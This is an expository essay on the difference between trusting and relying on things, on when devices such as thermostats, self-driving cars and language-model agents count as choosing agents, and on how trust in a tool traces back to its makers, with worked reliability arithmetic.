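# Trust in tools and trust in agents: when a machine chooses, and what that asks of its designers

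## What trust, reliance, tools and agents are

Trust and reliance are two ways of counting on something or someone. Philosophers, management scholars and computer scientists have tried to say how they differ, and the question now matters in practice because companies build machines that choose their own actions, such as self-driving cars. Ordinary English does little to show whether we trust these machines or rely on them, because people say they "trust" almost anything they count on.

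A climber counts on a rope to hold her if she falls. An engineer counts on a distance sensor to give the right figure. A motorist with a green light counts on the drivers in the cross street to stop at their red one. In everyday speech, people use the word "trust" for all three.

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who writes on ethics for robots and other AI systems, discusses the rope and the red light together. Kuipers (2023), in *AI and Society*, argues that in both cases counting on something lets a person plan with a simpler picture of the world. A climber who had to prepare for every way a rope might break would never leave the ground. She still checks the rope before she starts, and the motorist still glances at the cross traffic, but these checks take little effort compared with what the climber and the motorist gain. Kuipers nonetheless calls the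 rope's case a "subtly different meaning" of trust, because a rope makes no decisions.

A year earlier Kuipers, in *Trust and Cooperation*, had listed the main things people mean by the word:

- trust that a lifeless object has some property, for instance that a rope is strong or a sensor accurate;
- trust in the person or company that made or supplied the object;
- trust in a corporate or government body, such as the bank that holds one's savings or the Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines Americans can buy;
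- trust in members of one's community whom one does not know individually, such as other drivers at a red light;
- trust in someone who takes one's interests to heart.

The list separates the strength of the rope from the honesty and skill of its maker, which people easily confuse. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of a climber deciding whether to keep using an old rope. Nguyen observes that the manufacturer's good intentions do not settle the matter, because the decision depends on how people have used and abused that particular rope since it left the factory.

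### Defining trust and agents

Kuipers takes a definition of trust from management research. In *Not so different after all*, Rousseau and colleagues (1998) looked for an understanding of trust that several disciplines could share. They define it as "a psychological state comprising the intention to accept vulnerability", based on positive expectations of what another party intends or will do. The one who trusts is the trustor, and the other party is the trustee.

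Vulnerability means that the trustor has something to lose. Calling trust an "intention" makes it a state of mind that can exist before anyone acts on it. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had already distinguished being willing to take a risk from taking it in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), which the 1998 definition builds on. They also argued that trust has to be more than prediction. Their example is a superior who always "shoots the messenger" when bad news arrives. His staff can predict his reaction, so they keep bad news to themselves.

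The rope does not meet this definition, because the definition requires another party. The mention of behaviour would not exclude it, since engineers talk about how a rope behaves under load even though it has no intentions. Mayer and colleagues apply their own definition only where the trustor sees the trustee as acting "with volition". Kuipers reads the 1998 definition similarly. On that reading, the trustee is a decision maker who could exploit the trustor's vulnerability, which a rope cannot do, and the trustor counts on the trustee not to.

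In artificial intelligence, such a decision maker is usually called an "agent". Kuipers follows the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in defining an agent as something, natural or artificial, that perceives its surroundings, forms an internal representation of them, and acts on that representation to pursue its goals. (An estate agent, who acts for a client, is an agent in a different sense.) A driver who brakes at a junction is an agent because she sees the light, knows the layout, and acts on what she knows to get home safely. The rope meets none of these conditions. The sensor registers something about its surroundings, but it has no goal and doesn't act on the figure it produces. The rope and the sensor are tools, meaning inanimate things that people count on for a fixed property or function.

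Some devices are harder to classify as tools or agents. Each node on the internet keeps an up-to-date table of the other nodes within its reach, and the protocol uses these tables to select a path for every packet. Engineers sometimes call this cooperation. Kuipers concedes the similarity but does not count the nodes as agents, because they have too little internal state and too little freedom of decision. That is a judgement of degree, and he gives no threshold, so we cannot tell from the definition alone whether a given device chooses.

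### Reliance, disappointment and betrayal

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed. The philosopher Philip Nickel notes in passing in *Trust in Technological Systems* (2011) that reliance is a way of acting and trust is an attitude. A person can rely on something while doubting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is.

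Much of that disagreement goes back to Annette Baier, a moral philosopher who complained in 1986 that her field had almost nothing to say about trust. In *Trust and Antitrust*, she asks readers to imagine a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. People may have no choice but to go on buying there. They now rely on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish to protect his profits, but they no longer trust. Baier proposes that trust is reliance on another person's good will, and that reliance on someone's fear, greed or regular habits falls short of trust.

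Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by what happens when things go wrong. On her view, only trust exposes a person to betrayal. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with an alarm clock. When the clock breaks, its owner oversleeps and may be annoyed, but the clock has not betrayed her. If a friend had promised to wake her and did not bother, the friend would have wronged her. This would be a betrayal because the friend could have honoured her trust and chose not to.

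Many philosophers accept that trust, unlike reliance, can end in betrayal, but deny Baier's claim that good will explains the difference. In an example from Onora O'Neill that Nguyen reports, a patient trusts a doctor simply for her professionalism. Katherine Hawley explains the difference by commitment instead. In her example, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells it, a colleague regularly brings too much lunch to work and someone else eats the leftovers. That person relies on the colleague but has no complaint if one day nothing is left over. But if the two have come to plan their lunches together, a missing lunch calls for an apology.

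The driver at the red light is a hard case for this debate. He does not know the motorist on the other road and may stop only because he fears a fine. Pettit (2004) gives a careful driver as an example of someone others treat as reliable but not as trustworthy, since treating someone as trustworthy assumes a relationship that strangers on a road need not have. Baier, however, counts drivers, pilots and doctors among those to whom people entrust their bodily safety. Her usage seems better here. If the driver runs the light and hits the motorist, the motorist will rightly blame him because he could have stopped, whereas she would never blame a snapped cable. Rousseau and colleagues' definition also covers him, as it requires neither a relationship nor any particular motive.

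Baier adds that to trust people is to let them take care of something one values, with some discretion over how they do it. People who rely on a rope don't expect it to use discretion. A reader of her paper objected that a parent who sends a child to post a letter gives the child no discretion either. Baier replied that the authorities in Washington seal the mailboxes on Inauguration Day. The parent trusts a child who finds one sealed to do the sensible thing, which is to bring the letter home and not leave it on the ledge.

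### Where machines fall

Ten years after Baier, Karen Jones spelled out what this view means for machines. She argued that only things with wills can have good will, so only they are fit objects of trust. She could rely on her old car to get her about, but she called it "reliable rather than trustworthy". On the same page, in the sentence philosophers quote most often, she wrote that "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted."

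Jones probably meant organisations by "artificial agents". Just before this sentence, in the passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, she extends the idea of having a will to firms and government bodies, and Baier had already used the same pair of adjectives with firms and nations in mind. Still, the wording could include machines. A machine that met the conditions for agency would be both machinery and an artificial agent, so Jones's sentence would classify it in two conflicting ways. It is also unclear how much authority the sentence has, since Jones later gave up the good-will theory behind it. She had come to think that a narrow notion of good will fails and that a broad one covers any positive motive. Anyone who wants to say that machinery can be relied on but not trusted now needs another reason, and philosophers dispute whether there is one.

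Nguyen thinks people can trust objects, not only rely on them. Climbers say they trust their ropes, and they feel something stronger than disappointment when one fails. He thinks they are describing a real attitude, because to trust something is to stop questioning whether it will work. A walker on firm ground trusts it and thinks about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, she tests each step, relying on the ground without trusting it. When something she had stopped questioning gives way, she feels betrayed, much as people do when their memory fails or their hand shakes.

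This fairly describes how people feel, and it explains why "trust" comes so naturally in all three opening cases. But it weakens Baier's contrast less than it might seem to, because Nguyen says he is not trying to make simple objects a target of moral criticism. The climber may feel betrayed by the rope even though it has not wronged her. Nguyen offers the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside the kind people direct at agents.

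### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, roughly being competent and willing to do what the trustor counts on. Either can exist without the other, as when people trust swindlers or suspect honest strangers. Because a trustor with good evidence can still be wrong, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which may rest on such evidence, from well-grounded trust, in which the trustee is trustworthy.

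Mayer and colleagues name three factors by which people judge a trustee: ability, benevolence (whether the trustee means the trustor well) and integrity (whether the trustee holds to acceptable principles). Only ability has a clear counterpart in tools, which engineers call reliability. Nickel cites a definition of reliability as the probability that an item will do its job without failing, in specified conditions and over a specified time. A laboratory can estimate a rope's reliability by testing enough ropes until they break. No such test measures integrity, so people judge it by the trustee's reputation and by what they have seen the trustee do.

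Trust and trustworthiness are separate, so they may not match. Overtrust is more trust than the trustee deserves, and undertrust is less. A motorist who never looks at the cross street overtrusts other drivers. One who stops at every green light undertrusts them, and may cause the accident she fears. Kuipers regards both as dangers of any new technology, and gives the example of the surveillance data that governments and companies collect. Refusing all use of such data could leave a society helpless in an epidemic, while handing it over freely invites exploitation. Correcting a mismatch may therefore require people to trust more or less, or the trustee to improve.

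A person can manage all this if she knows whether she is dealing with a tool or an agent. She asks how reliable it is and, if it is an agent, also what it is likely to do with the freedom it has. In 2023, Kuipers classed AI systems as tools for the time being. He compared trusting their decisions to trusting his climbing rope, because both depended on reliable performance by a single fixed criterion. He expected that as the systems took on subtler judgements, people would come to assess them much as they assess one another.

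It is hard to say whether people count on a self-driving car as a tool or as an agent. A company builds the car from parts, such as distance sensors, which it can test as it would test any tool. But on the road the car does the driver's job of detecting a red light and stopping, and it may fail to do so. A motorist who crosses in front of it on green may be counting on it as an engineer counts on a sensor, or as she counts on the driver in the next lane.

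## When a device chooses: from a sensor to a self-driving car

A distance sensor and a self-driving car both take in information about the road, but only the car acts on it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) give a standard way for automation engineers to describe the difference. They split the work a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out.

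Suppose a self-driving car is approaching a junction. Its cameras and distance sensors pick up light and echoes (acquisition). Its software works out from these signals that there is a red light forty metres ahead and a cyclist on the right (analysis). The software then compares options, such as braking gently now or harder later, and chooses one (selection), and the brakes carry it out (implementation). The loop repeats many times a second, with new signals each time because the car has moved. A distance sensor on its own performs only acquisition.

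Parasuraman and colleagues place each function on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and a system can automate some functions more than others. A navigation app, for example, collects and analyses traffic reports by itself and proposes a route, but the driver still steers. They meant the model to help designers decide what to automate, judging each design mainly by how it affects people's performance. Human-factors researchers have since questioned this use. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Their criticism is about operators' behaviour, and the four functions are still a clear way to describe what the machine does.

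### A ladder of devices

A choosing device is a manufactured system that selects among actions according to what it perceives. Its choice rule maps what it perceives to the action it takes, whether a person wrote the rule by hand or a computer learned it from data. The devices below range from one that only measures to one that can do much of what a person can do at a computer.

| Device | What it perceives | Its alternatives | Who fixed the choice rule | What counts as failure |
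|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel-speed sensor | How fast one wheel is turning | None | It has no choice rule | A wrong or missing figure |
| Thermostat | The temperature of a room | Heating on or off | The manufacturer; the user sets the target | The room stays too warm or too cold |
| Antilock brakes | The speed of each wheel, and so whether one is about to lock | Hold, release or restore brake pressure | Engineers, who wrote the thresholds | A wheel locks, or the brakes let go when they should grip |
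| Automatic emergency braking | How far away objects ahead are, and how fast the gap is closing | Do nothing, warn, or brake | Engineers, who set the thresholds and often trained the part that recognises objects | The car hits something it could have stopped for, or brakes hard for nothing |
| Self-driving car | The road, the traffic, the signals and its own position | Any steering and speed that the road allows | The company's engineers, partly by writing rules and partly by training | A crash or a traffic offence, or a bad decision that happens to end well |
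| Language-model agent | Text, including instructions, files and the results of its own earlier steps | Any text or command that its software will pass on | The developer, by training and added restrictions; the user's instructions steer it | The task is not done, or the agent does it by means the user would have forbidden |

A language-model agent is a program built around a model that generates text, some of which the program treats as commands, for example to search the web or change a file. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) traces such systems to the decades-old aim of building machines that carry out complex or costly tasks for people without supervision. Nobody writes out line by line how such an agent should choose. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), developers give the system basic competence by having it imitate demonstrations, and can shape its behaviour further with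 reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. They then add restrictions and check the results, because small errors build up over a long task.

The entries in the last column of the table change in kind from the sensor to the self-driving car. To find out whether a wheel-speed sensor has failed, an engineer compares its reading with the wheel's true speed. An emergency braking system can miss an obstacle or brake when there is none, and an engineer who makes it quicker to brake, so that it misses fewer obstacles, will usually also make it brake unnecessarily more often. Someone has to decide how much of one error to accept in order to avoid the other. A self-driving car can do the wrong thing even when every part meets its specification. For example, the sensors may detect a cyclist and the software may recognise her correctly, but the car may still overtake too closely.

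### The SAE levels of driving automation

"Self-driving car" covers several kinds of system, and the motor industry distinguishes them with a scale from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineering. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) concerns systems that perform part or all of the "dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to it. It has six levels:

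- Level 0, no driving automation: a person does all the driving.
- Level 1, driver assistance: the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2, partial automation: the system does both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary.
- Level 3, conditional automation: the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
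- Level 4, high automation: the system does all the driving in certain conditions and also deals with its own failures, for instance by stopping somewhere safe.
- Level 5, full automation: the system can do this wherever and whenever a competent human could drive.

The "certain conditions" are the operating domain, such as the roads, weather and speeds in which a feature is meant to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language version of the scale, stresses that levels describe features, not whole vehicles. One feature may be for motorway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather, so the same car can be at Level 3 in a jam and Level 0 on a country lane. Under the SAE International scheme, the manufacturer determines both the operating domain and the level, so a level is closer to a description of how the designers have divided the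 work than to a test result.

Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when something breaks or the car leaves its operating domain. SAE International treats driving and coping with such an event as separate abilities, since a system can have the first without the second. For example, a Level 3 system may drive well in a traffic jam but still need a human when a sensor fails.

The SAE levels record how much of the driver's job a system takes over, and for how long, rather than how much the car chooses. In the 2016 edition, SAE International explained that safety systems that intervene only for a moment do not count as driving automation, because they leave the driver's role unchanged. A car with automatic emergency braking can therefore be at Level 0, although the system may decide to brake hard at speed when the driver has not touched the pedal. Even a Level 5 car need not decide whether, when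 or where to travel, because the standard leaves those decisions outside the driving task. Rozendaal, van Beek and colleagues (2020), in *Shift and Blend*, imagine a car that picks its own destination, such as a petrol station, and suggest that this would put it on a more equal footing with people. Such a car could have the same SAE level as one that goes only where its passenger tells it.

### The intentional stance

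Every device in the table except the sensor is a choosing device. It is harder to tell whether any of them is also an agent, with goals of its own, and researchers have proposed several tests.

The oldest account comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that there are three ways to explain what a thing does. From the physical stance, we explain it by the laws of nature. From the design stance, we explain it by what its parts are for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. For Dennett, the choice of stance depends on which explanation works best for the person who needs one, not on whether the thing is alive.

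Rozendaal and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that leaves the motorway early. An engineer could explain the exit from the design stance, as the result of calculations using live traffic data and arrival times. The passenger will more likely say that the car wants to avoid a jam. Both explanations are true, but the passenger's is far shorter, and it lets her predict that the car will leave early again the next time there is a jam.

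Very simple machines can invite this kind of explanation. The same researchers built a backpack with two distance sensors, light sensors and a small motor that pulls on the straps, so that the bag shifts away from obstacles and towards light. They note that people can read this as a "fear" of obstacles and a "love" of light. Sixteen master's students tried it, sometimes blindfolded. In one session, the researchers played the sound of fireworks from one direction while the bag pulled towards a lamp in another, to see whether the bag would seem to have a will of its own. Students also described the bag as a tool. One called it an obstacle detector, and others compared it to having eyes.

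Because of cases like this, the researchers do not treat "tool" and "agent" as opposites, and ask separately whether an object seems to serve its user's intentions and whether it seems to have intentions of its own. An object that seems to do both is a "partner", as a guide dog can be. These were small interview studies, and the students were not visually impaired, so the results are evidence of how an object can strike people but provide little evidence of what the object is.

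Páez, in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, raises two objections to taking the intentional stance towards robots. One is that the evidence that people really attribute mental states to robots is thin. In one brain-imaging study he cites, the areas associated with reading other minds did not respond to artificial agents, however human they looked, though other studies suggest the opposite. This objection weakens the claim that people naturally treat robots as minded, but it matters less to Dennett's test, since an explanation can be useful even if few people adopt it.

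His other objection is stronger. The stance relies on the assumption that the thing behaves rationally, and nobody has given a firm account of what that means. Páez notes that today's AI systems combine several learned components that can depart from any ordinary idea of rationality. An engineer who knows that a camera system mistakes shadows for obstacles will predict the car's braking better from that flaw than from the assumption that the car acts sensibly. The stance therefore predicts some of a car's behaviour well and the rest badly, and Dennett's test does not by itself provide a way to weigh the successes against the failures.

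### Weighing a rule against a goal

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. As what they call a "device", it follows a rule that gives an output for each input. As an "agent", it picks whatever best serves some goal. The observer then asks how probable the system's actual behaviour would be under each description, and uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, to work out which is more likely. If the observer starts with even odds, the formula is

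P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a cleaning robot returning to its charging dock meets three unfamiliar obstacles and gets past all of them. It might be following a fixed rule, such as "turn right whenever something is in front", which would get it past each obstacle with probability 0.2. Or it might be seeking the dock and choosing its moves accordingly, which would get it past each with probability 0.9. If the three attempts are independent, the probability of passing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 with the turning rule and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 with goal-seeking. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now about 91 to 1 for goal-seeking, or a probability of about 0.99.

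These odds are fragile. If the robot had got stuck at the third obstacle, they would have been only about 2.5 to 1 (0.081 against 0.032). An observer who began by thinking the turning rule a hundred times more likely would have ended up with nearly even odds, even after three successes. And if she had thought of a better fixed rule, such as "head for the dock's beacon and go round whatever is in the way", that rule might also have predicted each success with probability 0.9, and the run would have given her no evidence either way.

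Orseau and colleagues guard against this last problem by comparing many possible rules, taken together, with many possible goals, allowing for some mistakes on both sides. They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. Each rule could use only the kind of square in front of the triangle and the triangle's last move, but that still allows hundreds of trillions of rules.

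When the triangle ran in circles, the calculation favoured a rule over a goal by more than a hundred million to one. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured a goal by about 940 to 1. It still classified a triangle as an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. It classified a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall as a device, although someone watching might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

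Which description does better can depend on what the observer allows for. In a different run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then changed course and went to another. For this same path, the agent description did far better than the device description when the calculation allowed agents to change goals, and worse when it did not.

The method also has no category for things that are neither devices nor agents. It gave a triangle that moved at random for a hundred steps a 0.92 probability of being a device, only because that description fitted slightly less badly than "agent". And since the experimenters could dictate every move the triangle made, a high score for "agent" describes only the triangle's path, not its internal workings.

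### Changing what the actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its way of choosing, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues use the rock to object to judging a system only by what it actually does. The rock stops the water perfectly, so such a test may class it as an agent.

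They illustrate the test with a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to find this out. Heading left now gets the cheese with probability 0.7, so a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left, while a clockwork mouse that always turns right will not. By making many such changes and recording which ones alter the mouse's behaviour, an experimenter can work out which part of a system is making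 decisions and what those decisions are for.

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But if the thermostat's designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built it to do the opposite. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The system adapts to the effects of its actions during training, but generally stops adapting once training ends and the engineers freeze it, so the training process counts as the agent and the trained system usually does not.

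If a garage connected a car's steering the wrong way round, a human driver would notice within seconds and correct for it or stop. A self-driving car whose choice rule no longer changes might detect a fault and stop, if its engineers had planned for this, but it would not learn to steer the opposite way. People did or supervised most of the adapting before the car left the factory.

Passing this test would not make a machine much like a person. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition by Kenton and colleagues but calls it "functional agency", to make clear that it concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences. According to the paper, AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people do when discussing humans.

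### Does a thermostat choose?

If a self-driving car chooses because it selects among actions, then a thermostat chooses too. We can accept this, because it means only that a rule connects what the thermostat senses to what it does, and that someone had to decide on the rule. The rule fits in one sentence, and anyone who has read it can predict everything the thermostat will do. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between device and agent because "start heating if it is colder than the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple, so mentioning a goal adds nothing to the description.

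AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, plays the board game go. Orseau and colleagues point out that one part of it can play at a high level by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. A full mechanical description of that part would be mostly a very long list of numbers. Describing it as trying to win is much more helpful for predicting what it will do.

Kuipers did not count internet nodes, or routers, as agents because of their "limited state and decision freedom", which suggests a different way to separate thermostats from cars. State is what a device keeps track of, and decision freedom is the range of actions open to it. A thermostat keeps track of a temperature and a setting and can take two actions. A router, with its table of routes, has more of both state and decision freedom. A self-driving car keeps track of everything moving nearby and can combine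 steering and speed changes in many ways.

Kuipers's reason is more convincing if "limited" refers to the variety of what a device can represent and do, not the amount of state it holds. A large router's table may have hundreds of thousands of entries, but each one only specifies where to send packets for a given address. A self-driving car's software has to represent lanes, signals, pedestrians and what the pedestrians may do next.

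Even so, his reason and the causal test can disagree, because a device can have much variety and little adaptability, or the reverse. When a cable fails, sending a packet down it no longer has the same effect, so routers update their tables and send packets another way. Adapting like this is roughly what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. A trained driving system with a frozen choice rule can represent far more than the routers can, but it may adapt less.

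### Is a programmed choice really a choice?

Someone might also object that the car never chooses, because it only carries out its programmers' decision. This is nearly right for a thermostat, whose designer could foresee every case, but less accurate for emergency braking. The engineers set the rule that the car should brake when the gap closes too fast, but they did not decide that it should brake for this van on this wet evening. That depended on what the sensors picked up.

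The objection is even weaker when the choice rule is learned. Engineers choose the training examples and what to reward, but they do not write the resulting rule and may be unable to predict what it will do in a situation they have not tested. AlphaGo's developers, for example, did not choose its moves and could not have come up with them.

If the objection is instead that a choice with a mechanical cause is not a choice, it would threaten choice in drivers as well as in cars. Orseau and colleagues start from the observation that physics describes both agents and non-agents, so having a mechanical explanation cannot be what separates them.

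The objection is right that much of what looks like purpose in a simple machine comes from the people and the training that produced it, as the causal test shows. So "the car chose to brake" and "its designers chose to have it brake in such cases" can both be true. The designers chose a policy in advance, for situations they could describe only in general terms, and the car's software later selected one action based on the details of the actual situation.

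### Agency and the frame of description

The tests give different results for the same machine, and some researchers think no better test would remove the disagreement. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a "reference frame", a set of prior decisions about how to describe the system. They start from a common account in which an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in light of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a decision the observer has to make first.

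We can draw the boundary of a system to include a person's walking stick or leave it out. Whether a system looks like the source of an action can depend on which variables we choose, as Kenton and colleagues had pointed out about their own test. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can seem to have that temperature as its goal, and even a rock can seem to have the goal of rolling downhill. We need a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts if a change in output is enough, but not if the rule itself has to change.

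Suppose a self-driving car estimates how slippery the road is and keeps a longer distance in the rain. It behaves differently when braking achieves less, so it seems to pass the causal test, although its choice rule is the same as in dry weather and has only received a different input. Whether the car adapted depends on whether its estimate of grip counts as part of its policy or its surroundings, and an engineer could reasonably choose either. The same problem arises with the routers, whose tables could count as part of the rule or as an input to it.

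Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They don't formally define a frame or prove their claim, and they leave open how to choose a good frame. They describe the choices behind a frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong for practical purposes. An accident investigator who wants to know why a car hit a cyclist has good reason to include the car's software in the system and leave out the rain. Someone who wants to know why a whole fleet makes the same mistake also has good reason to include the company that trained the software. Once someone has fixed a frame, they can't choose the answer. Similarly, a car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but drivers can't pick whatever figure suits them once we've chosen to measure it against the road.

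### What comes in degrees

A thermostat and a self-driving car differ mostly in degree. Devices vary in how much they can represent, how many actions they can take, how widely they adapt, and how much it helps to explain their behavior by goals. None of these scales has a natural point at which a device becomes an agent, and a device can rank high on one and low on another. Whether a self-driving car is an agent therefore depends on which scale is meant, and on whether "the car" includes the company that trains and updates it.

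Once it is clear where a device begins and ends, the device either selects between alternatives or it doesn't. The wheel-speed sensor has no alternatives and the thermostat has two. A device with alternatives can choose the wrong one even if none of its parts has broken. For example, a thermostat that its maker set up badly can heat an empty house all summer. A person who relies on such a device therefore relies on both its parts and its choice rule, which comes from people who either wrote it or set up the training that produced it.

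## How trust in a tool leads to its maker, and trust in an agent to its choices

A distance sensor on the front of a car gives a reading of thirty metres. Whether that reading is right depends partly on the people who specified what the sensor had to measure and in what conditions, and on those who made, inspected, fitted and maintained it. Any of them could make a mistake, or cut a corner and hide it, so the driver depends on their honesty as well as their competence.

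| Stage | Who does the work | A failure of competence | A failure of honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers at the car company | They forget that the sensor must work in heavy rain | They know about the rain and leave it out to save money |
| Manufacture | The supplier's engineers and factory staff | A soldering machine runs too cool and leaves weak joints | The supplier switches to a cheaper part without telling the car company |
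| Inspection | The supplier's testers, or an outside laboratory | The test is too short to reveal weak joints | A tester signs for sensors he never tested |
| Installation | The car factory, or a garage after a repair | A mechanic mounts the sensor two degrees off | He notices and hands the car back anyway |
| Maintenance | The owner and the garage | Nobody knows that a seal needs replacing | The garage charges for a check it did not do |

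A mistake in the specification affects every car of that model, while a careless mechanic affects only the cars he works on. Inspection is meant to catch other people's mistakes, so a tester who signs off a car without testing it also lets the factory's honest errors through.

The first Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction in 1907, after failures at more than one stage. Nickel recounts in *Trust in engineering* that the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, extended a cantilever design beyond its previous uses without enough testing. He was also out of touch with the people on site, who could see growing signs of strain. Dozens of workers died. Most of the blame fell on Cooper, but the public lost confidence in the whole profession. Many new engineers in Canada still attend a ceremony where they acknowledge their responsibility to society and receive a ring as a reminder.

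### Driving over a bridge

Nickel considers a driver who says that she trusts a bridge to hold her car. Arguably, this adds nothing to saying that she relies on it. He calls her attitude "strategic reliance", which means counting on something for practical reasons, without thinking that it ought to take you into account or is committed to any standard. It would be odd to think either of these things about a bridge.

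It is reasonable to expect engineers to do expert work and avoid harming the public, because they present themselves as professionals and nearly all their codes of ethics commit them to both. Nickel describes trust in engineering as "linear but indirect", because it runs from the user through the technology to the engineer. Unlike a patient, who usually meets her doctor, a driver has no idea who designed the bridge and presumes that whoever did took suitable care.

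Nickel argued in 2011 that trust in something like a bridge is not simply trust in the people who built and maintain it. His example was his Honda. When he turns the key, he relies on the ignition to fire, and Honda's employees do not fire it. On his view, we can trust someone to do a particular thing only if we could rely on them to do it. So his trust that the car will start can't be trust in Honda's employees.

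This argument separates the two kinds of trust but leaves them connected. The driver does count on the employees to have built an ignition that fires, which they did or failed to do years ago. If the car doesn't start one morning, she cannot yet tell whether anyone has let her down, since the battery may just be old. She has someone to blame only if she traces the failure back to a person who was careless or dishonest.

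When people trace their trust in a tool to its maker, they now tend to look beyond the engineer. Nickel observes that after a bridge collapsed in Genoa, and after Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions came to light, the public began to distrust the companies and the authorities that oversaw them, sometimes in addition to the engineers. He attributes the change partly to governments, which took on more responsibility for technological risk in the twentieth century, and partly to the spread of auditing. Governments now leave some of the checking to accountancy firms and to the companies themselves. Adding an inspector can catch more mistakes, but it also means relying on one more person to be competent and honest.

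### Reasons for someone who cannot check

The driver can check almost none of this herself. A writer on The Society Pages, a sociology website, says people trade certainty for convenience and have to trust institutions to have designed, tested and maintained their devices properly.

Nickel thinks people can still have good reasons for such trust, and he describes two kinds of evidence that require no skill with probabilities. A user can learn that the designer would be fined, or would lose a good reputation or future business, if the product failed. She can also learn that independent people who share her values have risked their own reputations by vouching for the product. A certificate from a public authority with the power to punish failures would be useful evidence.

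But if the sensor is good, it is not obvious what the driver gains from having good reasons to think so. Plato raised this puzzle about a traveller to Larissa, who will get there with a true belief about the road whether or not he can justify it. Nickel gives Plato's answer that people easily lose beliefs they hold without good reasons. Suppose someone joins a social network because her friends have had no trouble with it. One friend then exposes their own private details by mistake and blames the software. The newcomer may now stop trusting the site, but she would have reason to reconsider if she knew that an independent body checks its privacy. Nickel adds that giving people sound reasons respects them as people who can make their own decisions.

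Evidence about fines and reputations mainly shows that the designer wants the product to work. Cooper presumably wanted his bridge to stand too, but it collapsed. To know whether the designer is competent, the user needs the judgement of someone who has examined the work.

### How often a sensor fails

If everyone in the chain has done their work well, the remaining question is how often the part fails, which the manufacturer can answer by counting failures. Suppose a sensor fails on average 100 times per billion hours of use. A billion hours is more than 100,000 years, so nobody could measure that rate by watching one sensor. But a manufacturer could run 10,000 sensors for 5,000 hours each, or 50 million hours in total, and expect about five to fail.

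If the rate stays constant throughout a sensor's life, the chance that it fails within 5,000 hours is about

5,000 × 100 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

A car that covers 250,000 kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres an hour spends 5,000 hours on the road. In engineers' terms, the sensor's reliability over that time is 0.9995. Most owners will never see it fail, but a company that sells a million of these cars should expect about 500 failures.

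Now give the car a second sensor of the same kind, and suppose it can manage with either. If the failures are independent, the chance that both sensors fail within the 5,000 hours is

1/2,000 × 1/2,000 = 1/4,000,000.

Among a million cars, probably none would lose both sensors. This assumes the car can tell which one has failed. If one reads thirty metres and the other sixty, at least one is wrong, but the car may need a third sensor to decide which reading to use.

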